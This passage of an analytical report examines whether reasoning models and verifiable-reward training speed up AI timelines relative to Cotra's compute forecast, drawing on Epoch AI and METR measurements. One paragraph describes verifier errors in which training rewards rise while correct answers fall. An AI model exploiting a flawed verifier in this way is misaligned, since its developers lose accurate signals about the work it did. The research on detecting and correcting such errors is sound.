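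The experiment also tested distillation, not reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about o1. Shen and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning in their chess experiments, found that its value depended on how much pretraining came before it. With small total budgets, their 20-million-parameter model did best when 5% of the compute went to reinforcement learning. With the largest budgets, the best share was 32%. So a gain measured at one scale and with one mix of training may not apply to others.

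### Old figures and other inventions

There don't seem to be any newer estimates of the same kind, although o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are long out of date. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research on the subject that runs to September 2026, includes no later estimate of the reasoning gain. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho still gives roughly 10× and says there is too little public data on compute used after pretraining to work out a trend. The method also needs an ordinary model for comparison, which won't be available if developers train every new model to reason.

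A tenfold gain is large for the field but not unheard of. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. Josephson's team tested three standard transformer improvements on a small version of GPT-2 and found that together they were worth about 3.5×. Josephson puts the transformer itself at 10× to 50× at large scale. According to Epoch AI, an earlier survey of improvements added after pretraining usually put them at 5× to 30× each, although many helped with only a narrow set of tasks.

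By these comparisons, reasoning training is among the biggest inventions of the past decade. But the forecast depends on how long ordinary progress would have taken to deliver the same gain.

### Converting the gain into years

To convert a one-off gain into years, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly rate of progress:

**Years of progress = log(gain) / log(yearly rate)**

Counting halvings of the compute requirement gives the same answer. A tenfold gain is 3.3 halvings, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10, and multiplying 3.3 by the halving time gives the number of years. The table shows the results for three gains. The smallest is the part that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training alone, and the largest is the top of Epoch AI's range for Claude.

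| Assumed pace of algorithmic progress | 3.2× gain | 10× gain | 100× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years (Cotra, short horizon) | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra, medium horizon) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3× a year (measured, pretraining only) | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× a year (Ho's best guess, all training) | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
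| 60× a year (MIRI's highest estimate) | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The choice of pace matters more than the uncertainty in the gain. At Cotra's pace for the medium-horizon anchor, even the 3.2× gain is worth more than three years, while at 10× a year, a 100× gain is worth only two years.

The bottom two rows understate how unusual the reasoning gain was, because both rates are based partly on reasoning models. The 3× rate is also an imperfect comparison because it covers only pretraining. Earlier progress after pretraining would be a better comparison, but there are almost no estimates of it. Epoch AI found one figure, also 3× a year, in Anthropic's safety policy, where the company calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

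At Cotra's rate, the training requirement halves every two years, which would make training 4 times more efficient between 2020 and 2024. A tenfold gain from a single method is much bigger than those four years of progress combined, so it looks like a break from the trend. At the measured rate of 3× a year, training would become 81 times more efficient over the same period. The tenfold gain would then add about half as much again, counted in orders of magnitude, which looks like ordinary progress.

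Counted the same way, a tenfold gain also uses up one of the three orders of magnitude of improvement that Cotra allows for the medium-horizon anchor, and one of the two she allows for the short-horizon anchor.

### One order of magnitude out of eleven

A gain worth several years of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date by fewer years than that, because hardware and budgets are improving at the same time. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The gap is roughly 11 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold gain closes one of them. The earlier hand calculations gave crossing dates of 2043 with Cotra's trends and 2030 with measured trends. The next table adds a tenfold gain in 2024 to those calculations.

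| Trends | Date without the gain | Date with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with the gain inside her thousandfold limit | 2043 | 2043 |
| Cotra's, with the gain on top of that limit | 2043 | 2039 |
| Measured (algorithms 3× a year, physical compute 3.6×) | 2030 | 2029 |

With Cotra's trends, a gain worth almost seven years of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by three and a half years, or not at all if it counts towards her limit. With the measured trends, effective compute grows almost elevenfold a year, so a tenfold gain saves about one year and a hundredfold gain would save about two.

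This supports Alexander's view that the change in 2024 was too small to explain why Cotra's forecast was so late. But the calculation treats reasoning as a one-time gain, after which the old trends continue. If reasoning training also raised the yearly rate of progress, the effect would keep growing.

It is also far from clear that a tenfold gain on exams means a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a transformative model. Cotra worried that such a model would need progress on several partly separate problems. If one essential skill is like the benchmarks where reasoning didn't help, the compute needed for that skill hasn't fallen, and this could delay the whole model. The relevant gain might then be close to 1×, even if the gain on maths was large.

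Scale could instead increase the gain. Cotra's anchors concern training runs many orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's, and the chess results suggest that reasoning training helps well-pretrained models more. If its advantage grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in small experiments, a tenfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would become roughly 1,000× at 10³⁰ FLOP. There is no evidence that it grows nearly that fast, but a single measurement at one scale can't rule it out.

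## Whether progress jumped once or sped up

On the measured trends, a one-off tenfold gain from reasoning training brings the forecast date forward by about a year, while a lasting speedup in algorithmic progress would bring it forward much more. Suppose the largest training run is 8 orders of magnitude short of the effective compute a transformative model needs. If algorithms improve 3× a year and physical compute grows about 3.6× a year, effective compute grows 10.7× a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 7.8 years.

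| What changes | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 |
| A one-off tenfold gain | 6.8 |
| Algorithms improve 9× a year instead of 3× | 5.3 |

The one-time tenfold gain saves one year however wide the gap to transformative AI is, while the faster pace saves nearly a third of the remaining time. The two savings are equal when the gap is about three orders of magnitude. A jump and a speed-up therefore lead to similar forecasts if transformative AI is that close, but to different forecasts under Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

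### Eight curves and four measures of capability

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In that study, Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. They choose the values that best reproduce the known scores with this formula:

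**Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale can cover many years because harder benchmarks can be used to compare models that have mastered the easy ones. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Another measure was METR's time horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight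 line.

The third measure combined several sets of maths problems, from school competitions to FrontierMath, using a formula like the one for the index. The last measure was WeirdML, in which models write code to solve classification problems. They get five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that could grow steadily steeper. The most extreme of these five was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

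A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, added one more model to the fit, and repeated. Its main conclusions held when it removed single data points and when it tried four ways of selecting the data.

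The separate lines predicted best on the index, the time horizon and the maths measure. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. Four index scores from Epoch AI's data are enough to show both effects.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
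| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The best score rose about 5 points a year between the first two models and nearly 13 points a year between the last two. At the old pace, it would have reached 132.5 by o1's full release, so o1 was about two years ahead of the trend.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The date is probably that early because the analysis fitted a line with a bend but no jump, and such a line has to steepen in advance to reach o1's score.

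The data behind the April 2026 result can't show whether progress moved to a new constant pace or is still accelerating, because several of the steepening curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The three measures also overlap, since the index includes some of the same maths tests and its scores closely track time horizons. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning model" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets.

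WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Developers may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, or the data from before reasoning models, which covers only about a year, may be too limited to reveal a change. Epoch AI doubts that its main result extends to all kinds of work. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and maths, where developers have concentrated their efforts and computers can check the answers.

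### Has the faster pace lasted?

On checkable tasks, it has. The table shows how METR's estimates of the growth in time horizons have changed.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Models since 2023, tasks revised in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

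The first three figures come from METR (2026). The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Some of the change in the table comes from revisions to METR's test rather than from faster progress. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its tasks. By spring 2026 the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, wrote that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which makes the November figure more trustworthy.

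The growth rate also seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and for their failed attempts. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days up to GPT-5, the best models passed 30 minutes in about October 2024. AIs thus covered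 much of the easier range before reasoning models were common, so the plot may understate how much progress sped up afterwards.

The evidence is much weaker for work that is hard to check. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

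Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. That gap could exist even if both horizons were growing equally fast, so Naam's finding about growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, although four months is a short period.

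### Reinforcement learning catching up

One explanation for the faster trend is that reinforcement learning compute grew rapidly from a low base. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI increased reasoning training compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months. Reasoning training typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. Josh You expected this gap to close as soon as 2026, after which reasoning compute could grow only about 4× a year, like training compute in general.

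The gap between reasoning training and pretraining compute seems to have closed on schedule or early. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training. At a tenfold increase every four months, the leading companies would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP about nine months later, by autumn 2025. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that its reasoning training already matched its pretraining compute that July.

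There don't seem to be any public figures on reinforcement learning compute since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw some of Anthropic's figures, but much of what METR learned is redacted.

Progress during the catch-up was faster but fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought larger reinforcement learning runs might produce time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and found no very large jumps.

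If the catch-up was the main cause, the trend should slow once the catch-up ends. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update showed no sign of this, so either reinforcement learning kept improving in ways that didn't depend on rapidly growing compute, or something else kept the trend going. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible.

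If this explanation is right, a forecaster could keep a constant long-run rate and treat the fast period as a jump spread over time. In the example at the start of the section, if algorithms improve 9× a year for two years and then return to 3× a year, the extra gain is ninefold. The gap closes in about 6.8 years, the same as with a one-off tenfold gain.

### Larger inference budgets

Benchmark scores would also rise faster if developers spent more on each answer every year. Spending has to keep growing to sustain the faster rise, because switching to longer answers raises scores only once.

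If the exchange rate Ord cites holds, a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. Doubling the overall pace from 10.7× a year would then require inference compute per task to grow roughly 35-fold every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-setting models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Even after allowing for cheaper hardware, that growth could explain only part of a doubling.

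Larger budgets explain even less of the growth in time horizons. Woodruff found that limiting the cost of AI to a small fixed share of what a human would cost barely slowed that growth.

To the extent that larger inference budgets explain the faster trend, algorithmic progress at a fixed budget has sped up much less, and forecasters shouldn't expect the extra growth to continue after those budgets stop growing.

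### AI speeding up AI research

The third explanation is that AI now does enough of the research to speed up progress. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

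Their public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

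Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. (She now works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) The factor is more than two because capability also depends on training compute, which is assumed to keep growing at its old pace. The rates in the example above give a similar answer, with algorithmic progress rising from 3× to about 32× a year. The gap of 8 orders of magnitude would then close in 3.9 years.

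Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra calculates that, if labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much research labour. The requirement rises as the easier ideas run out, and she estimates that it is now perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

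*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a good alternative explanation. The industry-wide index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mostly because OpenAI pulled ahead with reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by a similar amount. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the industry's best models speeding up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, so Anthropic's might simply have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

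METR's lower figure for all developers fits this reading, and so does its view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before its trend changed, so the delay needs explaining. Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models make continued faster growth more likely. AI probably explains some of Anthropic's current pace, but how much can't be determined from the public evidence.

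Tom Davidson argues that either answer should change people's forecasts. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he distinguishes progress due to more research effort from progress due to improvements becoming easier to find, as with reinforcement learning. People who doubt that AI has added much research effort have to conclude that each unit of effort now achieves more than they thought.

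If AI's help is the cause, a constant rate is the wrong model, because better models speed up the search for the next improvement. Suppose algorithmic progress starts at 9× a year and the number of orders of magnitude it adds grows by 50% each year. The gap in the example then closes in 3.5 years instead of 5.3. Cotra's 2020 calculation cannot represent this feedback, but Davidson's 2023 extension can. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the feedback later. Progress might also depend on algorithms that work only in larger training runs. Extra research labour would then achieve much less unless training compute also kept growing.

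## Training signal from verifiers and the limits of human data

More compute helps only if a model has something to learn from. Pretraining uses text people have already written, and the supply is limited. Reasoning training needs problems whose answers a computer can check, and the model writes its own attempted solutions. This may be the best argument that reasoning models broke the 2020 framework, because Cotra calculated how much data a transformative model would need but assumed that developers could get it.

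### How long human text will last

The last part of Cotra's formula, K × P^α, is the number of pieces of feedback that training requires. At her median size of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, it comes to about 650 trillion. If each piece were a single token of text, the model would need more than 2,000 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, and longer horizons would require even more experience. In one passage, Cotra writes that models had made little progress in learning how to learn because they were small and their horizons were short, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck".

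In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text written by people. If trends continued, they expected the largest training sets to reach roughly the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is optimal for their size. On Cotra's trends, somebody could afford the medium-horizon training run in 2043, more than a decade after the end of that range, while the measured trends move the date to 2030, within the range.

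Villalobos and colleagues thought progress might continue anyway if developers generated synthetic data, trained on data from fields that have plenty of it, or found ways to learn more from less. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress already means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, so extrapolating it doesn't require a growing supply of text. That is a fair reply, but the trend depends partly on better data, and much of that data currently comes from people. Developers enrich web text, pay experts to write out solutions, and build environments where a model has to recreate software that people wrote.

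### When no amount of compute is equivalent

A shortage of text also makes it harder to express the reasoning gain as a multiple of pretraining compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, model size and training data each grow with the square root of compute.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Extra text an ordinary model would need |
|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 32× |

If developers could find only three times as much useful text as they already had, they could scale up pretraining in this way by a factor of nine. After that, they would have to train larger models on the same text. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, leaving aside algorithmic progress, the term B / D^β depends on the amount of data, D, but not on the size of the model, so the loss can't fall below that term however large the model is. If a reasoning model outperforms an ordinary model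 at that minimum loss, making the ordinary model larger can't close the gap, and the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a very large gain may correspond to a "purely fictional" pretraining run. This hardly affects the tenfold estimate for early reasoning models, but it matters more for later models whose gains might be a hundredfold or more.

A forecaster can still calculate a compute equivalent by imagining an unlimited supply of similar text, much as Cotra does for her training requirement. But nobody could check the result by doing the training run, and it would no longer describe an option developers have.

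### Sample, check and reinforce

The main method behind reasoning models is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A pretrained model writes several attempts at each problem in a collection, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For code, the attempt has to pass a set of unit tests. The developer may also add a small reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.

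The training algorithm then compares the attempts with each other. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, so the mean reward is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, which is +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. The slightly improved model then writes its own attempts at other problems, so nobody has to write solutions for it to copy.

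In the version that DeepSeek used for R1, group relative policy optimisation, there is one more step. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is:

**Advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

The standard deviation in the example is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. A rare success therefore has a larger effect on the model than a common one.

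If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of getting any signal therefore depends on how often the model succeeds.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts give a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 99% | 8% |

With 64 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal nearly half the time, but this takes eight times as much computation as 8 attempts. No realistic number of attempts helps with a problem the model essentially never solves. As the model improves, easier problems also stop being useful, and the developer needs harder ones.

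A model can generate a lot of training data from a modest set of problems by attempting each one many times. In one experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 48,000 maths problems, which were the only data people supplied. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems and 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts, or an average of 34 per problem.

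### From board games to DeepSeek-R1

Expert Iteration and AlphaZero used this idea before it was applied to language models. They generated their own experience, and the rules of the game determined whether they had played well. Reasoning training usually replaces their search for good moves with repeated attempts at a problem, and the verifier picks out the good attempts.

AlphaZero learned without any human games, unlike its predecessor AlphaGo. Shen and colleagues explain why learning without human data isn't yet practical for language models. There are so many possible texts that an untrained network would almost never produce a correct answer and would get almost no reward. Reasoning models need human text to reach the point where they sometimes succeed.

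Self-play also provides problems of suitable difficulty, since the opponent improves along with the player. A maths problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so a person or another program has to keep finding new problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

DeepSeek's R1 was the first large reasoning model whose developer openly described this kind of training. R1-Zero, a related experimental model, came closest to AlphaZero's approach because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first being trained on examples of good reasoning. According to Yue and colleagues, many people concluded that this kind of training could lead models to discover new ways of reasoning, such as reflecting on their own work and refining it.

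### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when both results are equally likely. The average falls to 0.81 bits if the model succeeds 25% of the time and to 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time.

The 14-billion-parameter model's 1.6 million attempts therefore gave it at most 1.6 million bits of information, or about 200 kilobytes, about which answers were right. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so producing those bits may have required up to 27 billion tokens of output. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, which helps explain why a model learns so much more from an hour of pretraining than from an hour of this kind of training.

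A model can still learn something substantial from so little information per attempt. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go even though a game's result carries less than two bits. Having so little information means the model needs many attempts to learn, but it doesn't limit what the model can eventually learn.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. A set of unit tests, for example, might miss a bug and reward a program that doesn't work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out conditions under which rewards rise during training while the share of correct answers falls. They also showed that the information available during training generally isn't enough to detect these errors. They proposed auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training, which reduced the errors in their experiments. So a developer with an imperfect verifier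 still needs some other source of correct judgments.

### Does the training create new abilities?

The data limit would still matter if reasoning training only brought out abilities that a model had already learned from human text. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view. They gave models with and without reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

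An example with invented numbers shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average on one attempt | Likely to solve within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | Both |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | Only A |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

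Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. On a set of school maths problems, an original model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them the researchers found at least one attempt with valid reasoning.

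Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagreed in their 2025 paper *ProRL*, whose title includes the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they found that longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve, mostly on tasks where the original model had done badly. This suggests that some of the earlier negative results came from stopping training too soon or testing tasks that the original models could already do.

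Research from 2026 supports parts of both views. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* usually found that reinforcement learning improved success on one attempt but reduced success within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, training on maths raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

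In the same study, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original model, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used that strategy. The researchers also proved that a model can solve a wider range of problems just by using rare strategies more often, so a rise in pass@k doesn't prove that it has learned a new strategy.

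The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues also had mixed results. Reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that the model already preferred on hard puzzles. The model learned to consider more alternatives, but it didn't look further ahead, and it still struggled with sequences of more than five moves.

Several studies suggest that it is more useful to ask whether a model can already do the individual steps. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more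 numbers than they had seen in training and with unfamiliar arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult.

Making each step more reliable can greatly increase a model's success rate on long problems. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, it will complete the solution 36% of the time. The model could have learned this by practising on shorter problems, but not from 50-step problems alone, since nearly every group of attempts would have failed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way, by making the model better at subtasks it can already solve.

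Qu offers the best reconciliation. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it can do every step but rarely puts them together, training may teach it to do so, or may fail because there is no success to reward. If it can't do the steps, it must first learn them from other data. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution. After seeing a modest number of worked examples, they improved a lot.

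Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to write worked examples for problems near the limit of what each of their models could do, with 20 problems in each of three rounds. Together with reinforcement learning, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning. Cai and colleagues used very little outside data, which is encouraging for developers short of text, but the most advanced model has no stronger model to learn from.

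Whether a skill is strictly new makes little difference to Cotra's forecast, because a model that solves a problem once in 70,000 attempts can't do a scientist's job, while one that solves it a third of the time might. The dispute matters more for how long the gains will last. Human text doesn't limit how far reinforcement learning can go if it can combine familiar steps into ever longer solutions, but if it mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the gains will run out once the model produces them reliably.

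### Proofs and other tasks that are hard to check

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a verifier, but much valuable work doesn't have one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that automatic rewards usually capture only a narrow idea of quality, and that developers still need human judgments for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. It may take years to learn whether a research project was worth doing.

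Skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other tasks, but experimental results are inconsistent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. These models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The broad benchmark gains of early reasoning models don't settle whether skills carry over because, as Epoch AI points out, benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers and so overrepresent the tasks that suit reasoning training best.

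Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case. A verifier can compare a numerical answer with the right one, but a proof is an argument, and there may be many correct ones. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can reliably pass or fail it. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a person or a model has to judge the reasoning. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included general techniques for improving models on tasks that are hard to verify. Epoch considers this evidence that reasoning training can spread to more kinds of work, though it expects easily checked tasks to benefit most.

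In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only reproduce reasoning found in human text. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning contributed, because a finished proof doesn't show how much of the result came from pretraining, reasoning training or a long search at inference. Testing whether the model before reasoning training could have found the same proof might take an impossible number of attempts. Correctness is also unusually well defined in mathematics, so these successes don't show that similar training would work for management or experimental science.

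Developers can pay people to create problems and judge answers where no verifier exists. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. A billion dollars would pay 2,000 specialists $100,000 a year for five years. Cotra expected a single training run to cost about $100 billion by 2040. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for tasks that specialists know how to set and mark. Money helps less when specialists disagree about what counts as success or have to wait years to learn whether an answer succeeded.

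### A missing input or a new scaling law?

If verifiers only provide data that Cotra assumed would exist, they remove a possible delay but don't change her calculation. Critics of her framework must make the stronger claim that a model learning from its own attempts follows a different scaling law from the one in her formula.

Cotra's formula relies on a power law and does not accommodate the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. On that curve, success rates rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

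The most informative evidence is a law that Shen and colleagues fitted to both stages of training in their chess models:

**Score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)**

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score after the reference amount of reinforcement learning. The second is the effect of using more or less than that amount, and this effect grows with T.

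The loss from pretraining predicted the final score well. The absolute value of their rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. The researchers used the law to find the best division of compute, which gave reinforcement learning about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

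If this law holds for much larger models, human text both lowers the loss and makes reinforcement learning more effective. Verifiers would let developers keep improving their models after the text runs out, but each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would add only the same number of points, until success rates flatten. Reinforcement learning therefore looks like an extra term in Cotra's scaling law rather than a replacement for it. A replacement would require models to depend much less on pretraining, just as AlphaZero needed no human games, and none of these experiments comes close to that.

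For tasks with good verifiers, reasoning training mainly supplies the training signal that Cotra's forecast assumed would be available. Forecasters can keep her compute calculation if they add a term for reinforcement learning. For work that nobody can check quickly, her assumption about data is still unproven, and transformative AI could arrive later than her calculation implies even if the compute is available on time.

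## Observations on which the readings differ

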